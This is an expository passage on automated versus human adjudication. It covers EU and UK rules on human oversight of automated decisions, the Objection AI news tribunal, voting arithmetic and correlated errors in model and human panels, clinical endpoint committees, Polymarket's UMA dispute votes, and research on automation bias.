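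Courts and agencies depend on most losing parties accepting the result. If people regard a machine's ruling as illegitimate, they may appeal more often or refuse to comply, so an automated system could settle fewer disputes even if it were more accurate.

Some empirical evidence supports this claim. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), asked members of the public to judge the fairness of imagined legal proceedings. Participants rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than the same ones before an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI's procedure included a hearing and its decision was easier to interpret. People may therefore object to AI judges partly because they expect the procedure to be poor, and institutions can improve the procedure.

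The participants had nothing at stake, and attitudes can change with experience. In cricket, Sachin Tendulkar and Ben Stokes wanted the ball-tracking software to have more authority over the umpire. Acceptance can also be misplaced, as when courts trusted Horizon for years. Public opposition is a good reason to introduce automation slowly and offer a human alternative, but a weak reason to ban it permanently.

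### What European and British law requires

The law mostly regulates where a person must enter the process, without reserving every ruling to people.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling someone's benefits would qualify, but matching two invoices usually would not. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

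An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person issue the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that produces credit scores. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave the applicant a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied on it decisively. Otherwise, only SCHUFA would be able to explain the score, but it would have no duty to do so.

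The ruling matters to anyone who sells a verifier. If a company supplies fraud scores about individuals and a benefit agency almost always follows them, the law may treat the company as making the decisions. It is uncertain whether this applies when a caseworker gives the score a lot of weight but sometimes departs from it.

The EU is revising the GDPR. Member states have agreed a negotiating position, but talks cannot start until the European Parliament has one too, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

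The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general restriction in Britain's version of Article 22 with permission subject to safeguards, a change that took effect in February 2026. An organisation that makes a significant decision by automated means must tell the person about it and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. It makes automation easier than the EU rule does and relies more on people to complain, although many won't.

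In the EU, an online platform may remove a post automatically, but Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act bars it from deciding the user's complaint solely by automated means. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decision. Because the rule requires them to supervise rather than decide, software could still draft most of the answers. The user can also take the dispute to an independent body.

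Apart from its outright bans, the EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to AI systems with "high-risk" uses, which are listed in Annex III. These include assessing eligibility for essential public benefits and helping judges to research facts and apply the law. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, disregard their output and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's preamble adds that final decisions in court must remain "a human-driven activity".

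These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The delay is partly due to late technical standards. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing. Systems in use before the new dates will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though a separate provision covers those intended for public authorities.

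| Rule | Where a person comes in | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Before a significant decision, unless an exception applies | May 2018 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | When a user complains about a platform's decision | February 2024 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | After a significant automated decision, if the person asks | February 2026 |
| AI Act, Annex III uses | Overseeing the system while it is in use | December 2027 |

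### When human involvement counts

All these rules would be easy to evade if any employee's approval counted as human involvement. EU regulators' guidance on the GDPR therefore requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data.

*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), provides practical questions for assessing a human reviewer's role. One is whether the reviewer can change the outcome. A prison officer who passes on a report containing a prisoner's computed risk of reoffending cannot change the prediction or the judge's parole decision, so the officer's role does not make the process less automated. The reviewer also needs enough training to challenge the system. For an automated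 diagnosis, this means a health professional in the relevant specialty.

Staff with formal authority to override automated decisions may be unable to use it if their employer discourages them. The AEPD's example is an organisation that limits how many automated decisions staff may dispute, or penalises those who dispute them. The EDPS notes that even without a formal limit, staff may be afraid to override a recommendation in case it turns out to be correct. An agency that disciplines caseworkers for wrongly overriding recommendations, but never for wrongly following them, gives them a good reason to approve everything.

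Time is the easiest condition to check. The AEPD imagines a reviewer who receives 100 reports of 100 pages each every day. Over an eight-hour day, that is about 21 pages a minute, too many for anyone to review properly. The review must also come early enough to change the outcome. If an automated system blocks a passenger from boarding a flight, a review the next morning is too late to get them on it.

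An institution can use job descriptions and expected caseloads to apply these tests before it buys anything. Passing them makes a real review possible but does not guarantee that the reviewer will notice the machine's mistakes.

### Judgment and tools in an audit

In auditing, software can do much of the work, but a person makes the judgment. The auditor alone is responsible for the opinion on a company's accounts. Under existing international standards, relying on an outside expert does not reduce that responsibility.

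In August 2026 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) proposed changes to its audit evidence standard, ISA 500, and two related standards. *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (IAASB, 2026) describes a new definition of audit evidence for a digital environment and stronger requirements for evaluating whether information is relevant and reliable. The board chose general principles over rules for particular technologies and included guidance to help auditors judge when technology is appropriate. Comments are due by 15 December 2026, so the text may still change.

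Suppose an auditor has software compare a company's 200,000 invoices with its delivery records, and it finds 300 that don't match. Checking every invoice by hand would be impractical, and the software is probably better at it. But the auditor has to decide whether the delivery records were reliable enough to use, whether the 300 mismatches suggest fraud or late paperwork, and whether their total is large enough to affect the audit opinion. If the records were forged, the auditor cannot defend the opinion by saying the software found no problem.

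A principles-based standard won't become obsolete when the software improves, but "professional judgment" sets no minimum amount of checking. An auditor under pressure to cut costs could accept the software's results with very little thought and still call this a judgment. Inspectors would then have to work out from the audit file whether the auditor had actually exercised judgment.

### Objection's tribunal for news stories

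Objection, a company that opened to customers on 15 April 2026, had people collect the evidence and software give the ruling. Its founder, Aron D'Souza, had helped organise the lawsuit that bankrupted the gossip site Gawker. The investor Peter Thiel secretly paid for that lawsuit and later backed Objection. Anyone could pay to challenge a published statement. Prices started at $2,000, according to SAN's *This startup wants AI to police the media*, and went up to $15,000, according to Smith's *New Peter Thiel-backed venture lets anyone fight the press like a billionaire*.

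Objection said that once a complaint was found to be valid, it notified the author of the statement, who had 24 hours to respond before the investigation began. Investigators, some of them former journalists or intelligence officers, then gathered evidence, and both sides could submit their own. The system gave the most weight to primary documents and the least to untraceable anonymous sources. The "jury" included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, according to Novara Media's *A New Startup Lets Rich People Use AI to Target Journalists* (2026).

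Objection's *How AI-Powered Judgments Work* describes another program that instructed this jury to eliminate bias and hallucinations. Instructions can reduce errors but, as Xu's tests suggest, are unlikely to eliminate them.

Objection's rules also left unclear what would happen to an author if the evidence was inconclusive. Objection's *Author Notifications & Rights* put the burden of proof on the author and required "at least 51%" confidence in one interpretation, which suggests that an author who could not prove a statement would lose. But according to Objection's *Understanding the Verdict Categories*, a case with insufficient or conflicting evidence ended as "Indeterminable", and neither side lost. If the panel used a 51% threshold, that verdict would be very rare, because it would apply only when the probability was between 49% and 51%.

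The ruling was binding only if all parties had agreed to arbitration. If the author refused to take part, the company published a verdict anyway. A verdict against the author lowered their "Honor Index", a public credibility score. Objection's *How It Works* warned that silence "carries reputational consequences".

The first case concerned Gary Baum, a journalist at The Hollywood Reporter. On 21 April he received an email saying that Michael Sackler, a film financier and an heir to the Purdue Pharma fortune, had challenged an article Baum wrote five years earlier. In an extract in beSpacific's *Peter Thiel-Backed Tribunal Is Putting Journalists on Trial*, Baum recounts replying that the magazine stood by the article. The case's web page showed a clock counting down to the verdict.

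D'Souza defends the system mainly on grounds of access and consistency. He told Ward-Brennan, in *Meet the startup backed by Peter Thiel*, that the Gawker case had taught him how inaccessible justice is to most people, since even a famous wrestler could not afford to bring the case. His company, Objection, offered a ruling in as little as three days. He described human judges to SAN as "fallible" and overworked, and said that hunger, tiredness and a litigant's looks did not affect his system. Objection also promised to publish the evidence, the reasoning and the models' full deliberations, which is more than a jury provides.

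The complaint about cost is fair, but a $2,000 fee is still too high for many people. According to Baum, quoted by Talking Biz News, D'Souza described his ideal customer as someone like Sackler, with "low distribution but high wealth". The Intercept reports that D'Souza cited Posner and Saran's study as support on consistency, although they reject his reading of it.

Critics worried most about confidential sources. A reporter who has promised anonymity cannot produce the evidence needed to meet the burden of proof. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told SAN that important reporting depends on confidential sources. D'Souza did not deny that the system might deter such sources. The Intercept found that Objection was using an anonymous investigator in a case about the death of an Amazon worker, and that the listed evidence left out the original news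 report. D'Souza said the company would name the investigator when the case ended, and that anonymity until then guarded against bribery.

Ruane also rejected the claim that the software was unbiased, because people decide what it should prioritise. Salon (2026) similarly argued that trusting such tools means assuming their builders have no stake in the results.

Most of these objections would still apply if three retired judges replaced the models. The complainant would still pay the tribunal, the author would still bear the burden of proof, and the company would still publish rulings on people who never agreed to take part. Fixing those problems would leave the narrower question of whether a panel of models can weigh such evidence reliably, which the company could begin to answer by testing the panel on claims with known answers.

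Objection took its site down in late May, about six weeks after launch. A notice said the company was rebuilding "due to feedback". D'Souza told The Intercept that customers had asked for more complex investigations and were willing to pay much more for them.

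## Composing a panel and settling its splits

When a case goes to human adjudicators, the institution must decide how many should rule on it. At the Miami immigration court, a Colombian applicant's chances depended heavily on which single judge heard the case. A panel can reduce the effect of who is assigned, but it improves accuracy only if its members make different mistakes.

### What a majority adds

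Suppose three panel members each get 80% of cases right and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet published this argument in 1785. The same argument shows that if each member is right less than half the time, the majority is right less often than a single member.

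| How often each member is right | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

If most people misread a particular kind of case, a larger panel is more likely to get it wrong.

The gain disappears if the members always err together. Three such members are right 80% of the time, no more often than one member alone, but cost three times as much. Members who trained together, read the same incomplete file or see the same machine verdict will fall between these extremes. An institution can reduce shared errors by choosing people with different backgrounds and letting them look for evidence separately.

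Adding members can also make a panel less accurate than its best member. If a specialist is right 95% of the time and two generalists are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote of the three is right 88.9% of the time.

The number of votes needed to accept a claim affects which mistakes the panel makes. With three independent members who are each right 80% of the time, a simple majority accepts 10.4% of false claims and rejects 10.4% of true ones. If accepting a claim takes all three votes, the panel accepts only 0.8% of false claims but rejects 48.8% of true ones. When true and false claims are equally common, requiring unanimity does less harm than a simple majority only if wrongly accepting a claim is more than four times as bad as wrongly rejecting one. An institution that has set its standard of proof at 0.5 can therefore undo that choice through its voting rule.

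### Three models with the same blind spots

Language models are cheap panel members, but they often make the same mistakes. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested a panel of three models on 1,189 questions with known outcomes from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on future events. An OpenAI model, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, all since overtaken by stronger models, received the same search results and answered yes or no. Individually, they were right between 81.2% and 82.4% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but it was right only 82.9% of the time.

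All three models were wrong together on 114 questions. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on about seven. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

Some of the overlap came from the shared file. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, so all three models answered no. Separate searches might have helped. In another case, the sources implied that a budget bill would cut Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, by more than the $800 billion in the question. All three models answered no because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. Many human adjudicators would be just as cautious, and adding a fourth model that required the same confirmation would not change the result.

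The panel's voting pattern was more informative than its majority verdict. Kota grouped the questions by whether the models agreed and by their average stated confidence.

| | Higher confidence | Lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 97.9% right (563 questions) | 75.4% right (415) |
| Two against one | 56.5% right (46) | 58.2% right (165) |

A two-to-one majority was only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, so a split among models is a good reason to pass the case to a person. Unanimity is less reassuring on unsettled claims than on the questions in this test, which all had definite answers. Xu's panel of three models was unanimous on about half of the unsettled claims that it wrongly judged yes or no.

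Kota also ran a version in which the models read one another's reasoning and could change their answers. It was right only 76.1% of the time. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, so the figures don't support Kota's explanation that accuracy fell because confident models talked others out of correct answers. When all three models agreed before any discussion, they were right 80.2% of the time, compared with 88.3% for unanimous answers in the version without discussion. Something else, perhaps a difference in the instructions, must explain most of the gap, so the experiment doesn't show whether discussion helps or harms a panel of models.

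### How a clinical-trial committee reads a case

Clinical trials have a well-developed procedure for human panels. A trial of a heart drug might count heart attacks and deaths from heart disease as its endpoints, the events that show whether the drug works. The records often leave room for doubt about whether a particular patient had one. Many trials therefore give the question to an endpoint committee, a group of specialists who do not treat the trial's patients. A typical committee works like this:

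1. Before the first case, the committee adopts written criteria. A heart attack might require a rise in a blood marker together with symptoms or a change in the heart's electrical trace.
2. Staff collect the patient's records and remove anything that reveals which treatment the patient received.
3. Two physicians read the file independently, and neither sees the other's answer.
4. Staff or software compare the two answers. If they match, the ruling is final.
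5. If they differ, a third physician decides, or the committee discusses the case until it reaches a decision.

Hiding the treatment matters because a physician who hopes that the new drug works may read an ambiguous file in its favour.

The procedure also takes fewer readings than a full panel of three. Suppose that readers are independent and right 90% of the time. In 100 cases, the first two agree on 82 and are right on 81 of those. A third reader gets about 16 of the other 18 right, for a total of about 97. A full panel would be right just as often, since a third vote can't change the result when the first two agree, but it would need 300 readings instead of 218. The procedure still misses cases that both readers get wrong, because nobody looks at them again unless the committee also checks a sample of agreed cases.

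A third reader keeps the opinions independent and always produces a result on a yes-or-no question. A discussion lets a reader point out a blood test that others overlooked, but it also lets a senior physician dominate. It makes sense to discuss splits that come from overlooked evidence and to use a third reader for those that come from judgment. Neither method supplies missing records, so the committee still needs a default outcome. Many heart trials, for example, count a death of unknown cause as a death from heart disease.

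The choice of adjudicator can change the counts considerably. In PURSUIT, a 1990s trial of the drug eptifibatide, the committee found that 14.2% of patients on the drug and 15.7% on placebo had died or had a heart attack within 30 days. The treating doctors' assessments gave roughly 8% and 10%. Both sets of figures favoured the drug. A 2016 Cochrane review of 47 trials, with about 275,000 patients, found that treatment effects estimated from central committees' rulings did not differ on average from those estimated from local doctors' rulings, with a ratio of 1.00 and a plausible range of 0.97 to 1.04.

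This weakens the case for paying for a committee in every trial, but not the case for a second reader at a benefit agency. A trial can tolerate mistakes that fall equally on both treatment groups because its purpose is to compare them, whereas an agency's mistakes affect individual applicants.

### Software measured against the committee

In *Natural Language Processing for Adjudication of Heart Failure in a Multicenter Clinical Trial*, Cunningham, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested whether software could reproduce a committee's rulings. They used records from 4,060 hospital stays in a flu vaccine trial, 1,074 of which the committee had attributed to heart failure. A program already trained on a single health system's records agreed with the committee on 87% of the stays, with a kappa of 0.69.

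The program identified 94% of the committee's heart-failure cases and cleared 84% of the other stays. The other stays were nearly three times as common, so the program produced roughly 480 false alarms and 65 misses. The committee had rejected about a third of the stays that the program attributed to heart failure. After further training on the trial's records, the program's agreement with the committee rose to 93%, close to the 94% agreement between the committee's reviewers.

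A program this good could replace one of the two initial readers, with a person settling every disagreement. But a program trained on a committee's past rulings also learns the committee's habits, so its errors will probably overlap with those of the remaining reader.

Two methods can report similar totals but disagree about individual patients. Guimarães, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2017) compared physicians' rulings with the diagnosis codes on insurance claims, which software can search cheaply, for patients who had survived a heart attack. The claims showed serious bleeding in 5.0% of patients within a year, and the physicians found it in 5.4%. But kappa was only 0.24, so the two methods mostly identified different patients. For new heart attacks, where the codes are more specific, kappa was 0.76.

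### Editors, raters and directors

When PolitiFact's three editors don't reach a consensus, two votes can settle the rating. But there are six possible ratings, so the editors might choose three different ones, such as Mostly True, Half True and False. The middle rating is then a sensible result, because two of the three editors would probably prefer it to any higher rating, and two would probably prefer it to any lower one.

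A vote within one newsroom is quick, but the editors share guidelines and colleagues, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes. In *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (2018), Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact's ratings with those of the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. The two organisations agreed much less often about claims in the middle of the scale than about clear truths and falsehoods. A unanimous vote by editors at one organisation is therefore weak evidence that "Half True" was the only reasonable rating.

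Community Notes, on the social network X, deliberately looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers write notes to correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. Under a simple majority, whichever political side had more volunteers could decide. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after the system's original title, described a formula that prevents this:

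predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating across all notes and i_u is how generous a rater usually is. The software infers each rater's position on a scale, f_u, from past ratings, and gives each note a position, f_n, on the same scale. The product of the two is high when a note appeals to the rater's side. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after accounting for that appeal. In the 2022 version, X displayed a note if i_n was at least 0.40.

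In a simplified example, 90 raters on one side all find a note helpful and ten on the other side all reject it. Its raw approval is 90%, but a rater midway between the sides would be expected to approve it only half the time. If 80% of each side approves another note, the midway estimate is 80%. The second note should appear despite its lower raw approval. The majority arithmetic applies here too, since agreement between people with different biases is less likely to come from a shared mistake.

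If the two sides do not agree, the note keeps the status "Needs More Ratings" and most users see the post without it. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90% of 1.76 million notes had never reached the public. Many were probably poor or attracted too few ratings. But the rule cannot distinguish an accurate note that one side dislikes from a partisan note that one side likes. It suits a platform that would rather leave a post alone than appear to take sides, but it would not work for a court, which has to reach a decision.

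An audit committee has to settle a dispute between two parties who both have an interest in the result. Suppose the furniture wholesaler with the overvalued inventory were listed in the United States. The auditor wants to reduce the inventory's value by €200,000, and the managers will accept only €50,000. The committee hears both sides and might ask for recent sales figures for the same items. Under American auditing standards, the auditor must tell the committee about any significant disagreement with management, even one they have since resolved, so managers can't keep a dispute from the committee by pressuring the auditor to give in.

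The committee can require the managers to change the accounts, but it cannot write the auditor's opinion. If it sides with the managers, the auditor can still refuse to approve the figures, and the SEC will not normally accept accounts when the auditor has qualified its opinion because of a misstatement. This gives the auditor considerable power, although the committee's ability to dismiss the auditor limits it. Committee members also have some interest in the result, because a large correction may embarrass the whole board. American rules limit that interest by barring them from taking consulting fees from the company, though they may still receive directors' pay.

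### Bonds, challenges and votes at Polymarket

Polymarket has much weaker protection against conflicts of interest. It is a prediction market, where a "yes" share pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so somebody has to rule on what happened. When traders dispute the outcome, people who hold a cryptocurrency token called UMA usually make the ruling. Most of them are anonymous, and they may vote on questions they have bet on.

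According to Polymarket, anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and anyone else then has two hours to challenge it by posting the same amount. If no one does, the proposal becomes the result. The first challenge leads to a new proposal, and a second sends the question to holders of UMA tokens. They debate it for 24 to 48 hours on Discord, a chat service, and then vote for about two days. Each vote is weighted by the number of tokens the voter holds. A proposer who was wrong or too early loses the bond.

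This seems to work well for ordinary mistakes. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,323 UMA votes and found that 54% ended in "too early", meaning someone had proposed an answer before the market's rules allowed one. A challenge and a vote corrected these mistakes without any work by the company. Polymarket also points out that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a vote.

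The vote can be wrong, but Liu and colleagues explain that the winning vote defines the correct outcome and nobody checks it independently. In March 2025, a market with about $7 million in trading asked whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. The winning vote was "yes", although no qualifying agreement existed.

A wrong result can be very profitable. Once the true answer is clear, shares in the wrong answer may cost two cents each, so someone who buys a million of them for $20,000 will receive $1 million if the vote goes the wrong way. Liu and colleagues compared the value of open bets in 3,029 disputed markets with the value of the tokens needed to control the vote (65% of the votes cast). The bets were worth more in 24 markets, under 1% of the total, though open bets are only a rough measure of what one attacker could win. But an attacker who succeeds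 also keeps the tokens, and loses only as much as their price falls because of the scandal.

A few holders could control a vote if they acted together. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, reported that the five largest UMA wallets held 45.6% of the votes and the 13 largest more than 65%. A May 2026 *Wall Street Journal* investigation of a year of votes, republished by Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputes. It also linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome.

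These figures do not show how often a bet changed a result. James Fry, a spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA, told the *Journal* that the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from traders who had lost money. A former member of a voting committee, who uses the name Scout, admitted betting on disputes he voted on. He argued that voters without a stake spend "five minutes max" on research, while those with money at risk look for the right answer.

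Scout has a point about effort, but a trader with a large bet has a reason to find evidence for one side. It would be better to let traders submit evidence and argue their case while other people vote, as courts do with parties. UMA would find this hard to enforce, because a trader can bet from one anonymous wallet and vote from another.

UMA also fines people who vote with the minority, to push voters towards the correct answer. This works if everyone expects the others to vote for the truth. But a small holder who thinks "yes" is right, and expects the largest holders to vote "no", can avoid the fine by voting "no". Voters then stop giving independent opinions, so hundreds of them may add little to the judgment of ten. *SoK* suggests secret ballots and panels drawn from a subset of holders, possibly chosen by expertise. UMA already conceals votes until voting ends, but a large holder can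 still announce a position during the debate.

The ruling on a June 2026 agreement between the United States and Iran shows how these problems combine with an unclear question. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*, reported that nine holders had half of the voting power. The market required a "permanent" end to hostilities, but the agreement gave the two countries 60 days to negotiate a final settlement, which suggests that it was temporary. The market still settled as "yes", according to NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт*, and at least three wallets that had bet on "yes" voted for it. Three wallets among 565 voters may not have changed the result, but the losing traders had good reason to be suspicious.

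In October, The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reported a redesign that lets Polymarket settle markets using several sources, and UMA remains one of them.

### Did Strategy sell in time?

The company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, holds large amounts of bitcoin. Polymarket traders bet on whether it would sell any by 31 May 2026. On 1 June, the company disclosed in an SEC filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May. Traders twice proposed "no" as the answer and others twice challenged it, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026), so the dispute went to a vote.

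Polymarket then told voters that nothing had confirmed the sale within the market's timeframe, and that later confirmation did not count. The market settled as "no". Two traders who had bought "yes" shares sued in New York. According to ReadWrite's *Polymarket lawsuit challenges Bitcoin market resolution rules*, they argue that the bet was on the sale, which the filing merely documented, and that the company changed the rules after the event. Under Polymarket's own procedure, a clarification cannot change a question's fundamental intent.

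By the time of the vote, the evidence was conclusive that the sale had happened in May. The dispute was over whether the sale only had to happen by the deadline or also had to be publicly proven by then. A reasonable argument for requiring proof is that a "no" could otherwise remain open to revision for years and nobody could collect their winnings. PolitiFact similarly judges a statement on the information available when the speaker made it. But traders needed to know about such a rule before they bet. A rule allowing a few days for company filings would have avoided the problem.

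A panel whose members had no bets could also have split on this question, so the result does not prove that voters acted in their own interest. The conflict of interest is still harmful, because traders who lose cannot tell a defensible reading from a self-serving one. Traders also can't easily tell who the final adjudicator is. Polymarket's terms disclaim responsibility for disputes, yet the company writes the questions and issues clarifications. The Defiant reported that Polymarket could not override this vote, while the *Journal* found that it had overruled UMA on rare occasions.

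### Why agreement with the vote is not accuracy

A language model has no bets, which makes it an attractive replacement for voters who do. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket questions that had since settled. The models could search the web but were told to use only information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered every question three times, and the researchers took the majority answer.

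DeepSeek V3.1 matched the official outcome on 232 questions (89.58%), Qwen Max on 231, and the weakest model on 185. Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three runs on 96% of the questions. Wen and colleagues call the match rate "consistency with UMA", an appropriate term because UMA's result was the only benchmark.

Suppose that UMA was wrong on 26 of the 259 questions and that every question had a yes-or-no answer. DeepSeek disagreed with UMA on 27. If those 27 included all of UMA's mistakes, DeepSeek was right on 258 questions, or 99.6%. If they included none of them, DeepSeek repeated all 26 mistakes and made 27 of its own, leaving 206 right answers, or 79.5%. Its rate of agreement with UMA is the same in both cases. To match UMA on every question, a model would have to reproduce every manipulated result, and correcting one would lower its agreement score.

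The models may also have predicted the outcome without judging the evidence. Before a vote ends, the web can contain the market's current price and traders' guesses about how the largest holders will vote. The date restriction was an instruction rather than a filter, so a model might even have found the result. The sample covers markets with at least one challenge, and a market with only one challenge can settle on the second proposal without a vote, so some of the 259 outcomes may never have gone to UMA's voters.

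The endpoint-committee study also measured agreement, but against a much better standard. The committee's members did not know which treatment the patients had received, had no bets on the answer, and agreed with one another 94% of the time when they read the same records. A comparable test for Polymarket would give several readers, who have no bets and cannot see UMA's result, the disputed questions and the rules as they stood before any clarification. The researchers could then compare both the models and UMA with those readers, and set aside the questions on which the readers could not agree.

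## Keeping human review independent of the machine

The two physicians on an endpoint committee read the same file without seeing each other's answers. A person who reviews a software decision usually sees it before opening the file, so the review is not independent in the same way.

Suppose a verifier gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong. A reviewer who reads the files independently and errs 10% of the time will repeat about 10 of those mistakes and disagree with the verifier on the other 90, which can then be rechecked. That reviewer will also wrongly disagree with about 90 correct verdicts, and those will need rechecking too. A reviewer who sees the verdict first and accepts it in 60 of the 100 bad cases will disagree less often but leave those 60 mistakes unnoticed.

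### How a review becomes a formality

A reviewer who sees the machine's verdict first judges whether it is acceptable instead of working out what the evidence shows, and a wrong verdict can still seem acceptable. This matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because the file then contains something to support either answer.

Lack of time makes it worse. Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, told the *Financial Times* that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (reported by Hindi, 2025, in *Green*). A reviewer may also lack the underlying evidence. A caseworker who receives only "income mismatch, probable fraud" cannot discover that an employer reported the wrong month's pay.

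The last cause is requiring staff to explain in writing why they departed from a recommendation, as many organisations would want, but not why they followed one. Agreeing then takes one click, while overriding takes a paragraph and perhaps a conversation with a supervisor, so a caseworker with forty files left will tend to agree in doubtful cases. Requiring reasons for both decisions removes this difference, though staff can paste the same sentence into every file.

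According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. An institution can therefore probably reduce it.

### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

A reviewer can rely on a machine's advice too much or too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A caseworker over-relies by approving a false finding of fraud, and under-relies by dismissing a correct one because the applicant seemed honest. Warnings about automation bias address over-reliance, but staff who take them too seriously will start to reject good advice.

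Reviewers can also overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls this an error of omission and distinguishes it from an error of commission, in which people follow bad advice.

### Are two heads better than the better one?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 studies of people working with AI, mostly with software older than today's language models. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, with a Hedges' g of −0.23. Hedges' g is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. Combinations gained when people were better than the software and lost when the software was better.

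Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise in October for generative AI, using an almost entirely different set of studies.

| Comparison | Results pooled | Hedges' g | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | 1,955 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | 171 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 puts the average assisted person above about 70% of unassisted people. A g of −0.35 puts the average human-machine combination above only about 36% of results from the better performer working alone.

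An agency whose staff decide everything can thus expect some benefit from giving them a good model. If its verifier is more accurate than its staff, having the staff review every verdict may lower accuracy. The second finding is weaker than the first, because few experiments measured the AI alone and the results varied widely. The tasks also included creative work, which has little to do with ruling on facts. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step.

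Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation across studies, but it fits the deferral rule, which sends each case to the person or system likely to decide it well.

### What 46 physicians did with the advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded reviewers' mistakes one decision at a time, which shows detail that averages leave out. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries first answered each of 16 questions alone. They then saw the reply of a language model that cites medical sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts show how their first answers compared with the model's.

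| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 decisions | 48 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 |

The software was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). The physicians would have been about five percentage points more accurate if they had accepted all its answers, and would have reached 94% if they had always recognised the better answer.

They made both errors at almost the same rate. When they were wrong and the software was right, they failed to adopt its answer in 61 of 171 cases (36%). When they were right and the software was wrong, they gave up their own answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). Under-reliance led to more wrong answers than over-reliance only because the software was usually right.

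Physicians were more easily swayed by a reply, right or wrong, when they thought a cited source supported it. They adopted a correct reply 77% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, and 34% of the time if they thought none did. When the reply was wrong, they abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases where they thought a source supported the reply, and in 2 of 25 where they thought none did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign these impressions at random, so physicians who already found a reply convincing may have read its sources more generously. The numbers are also small.

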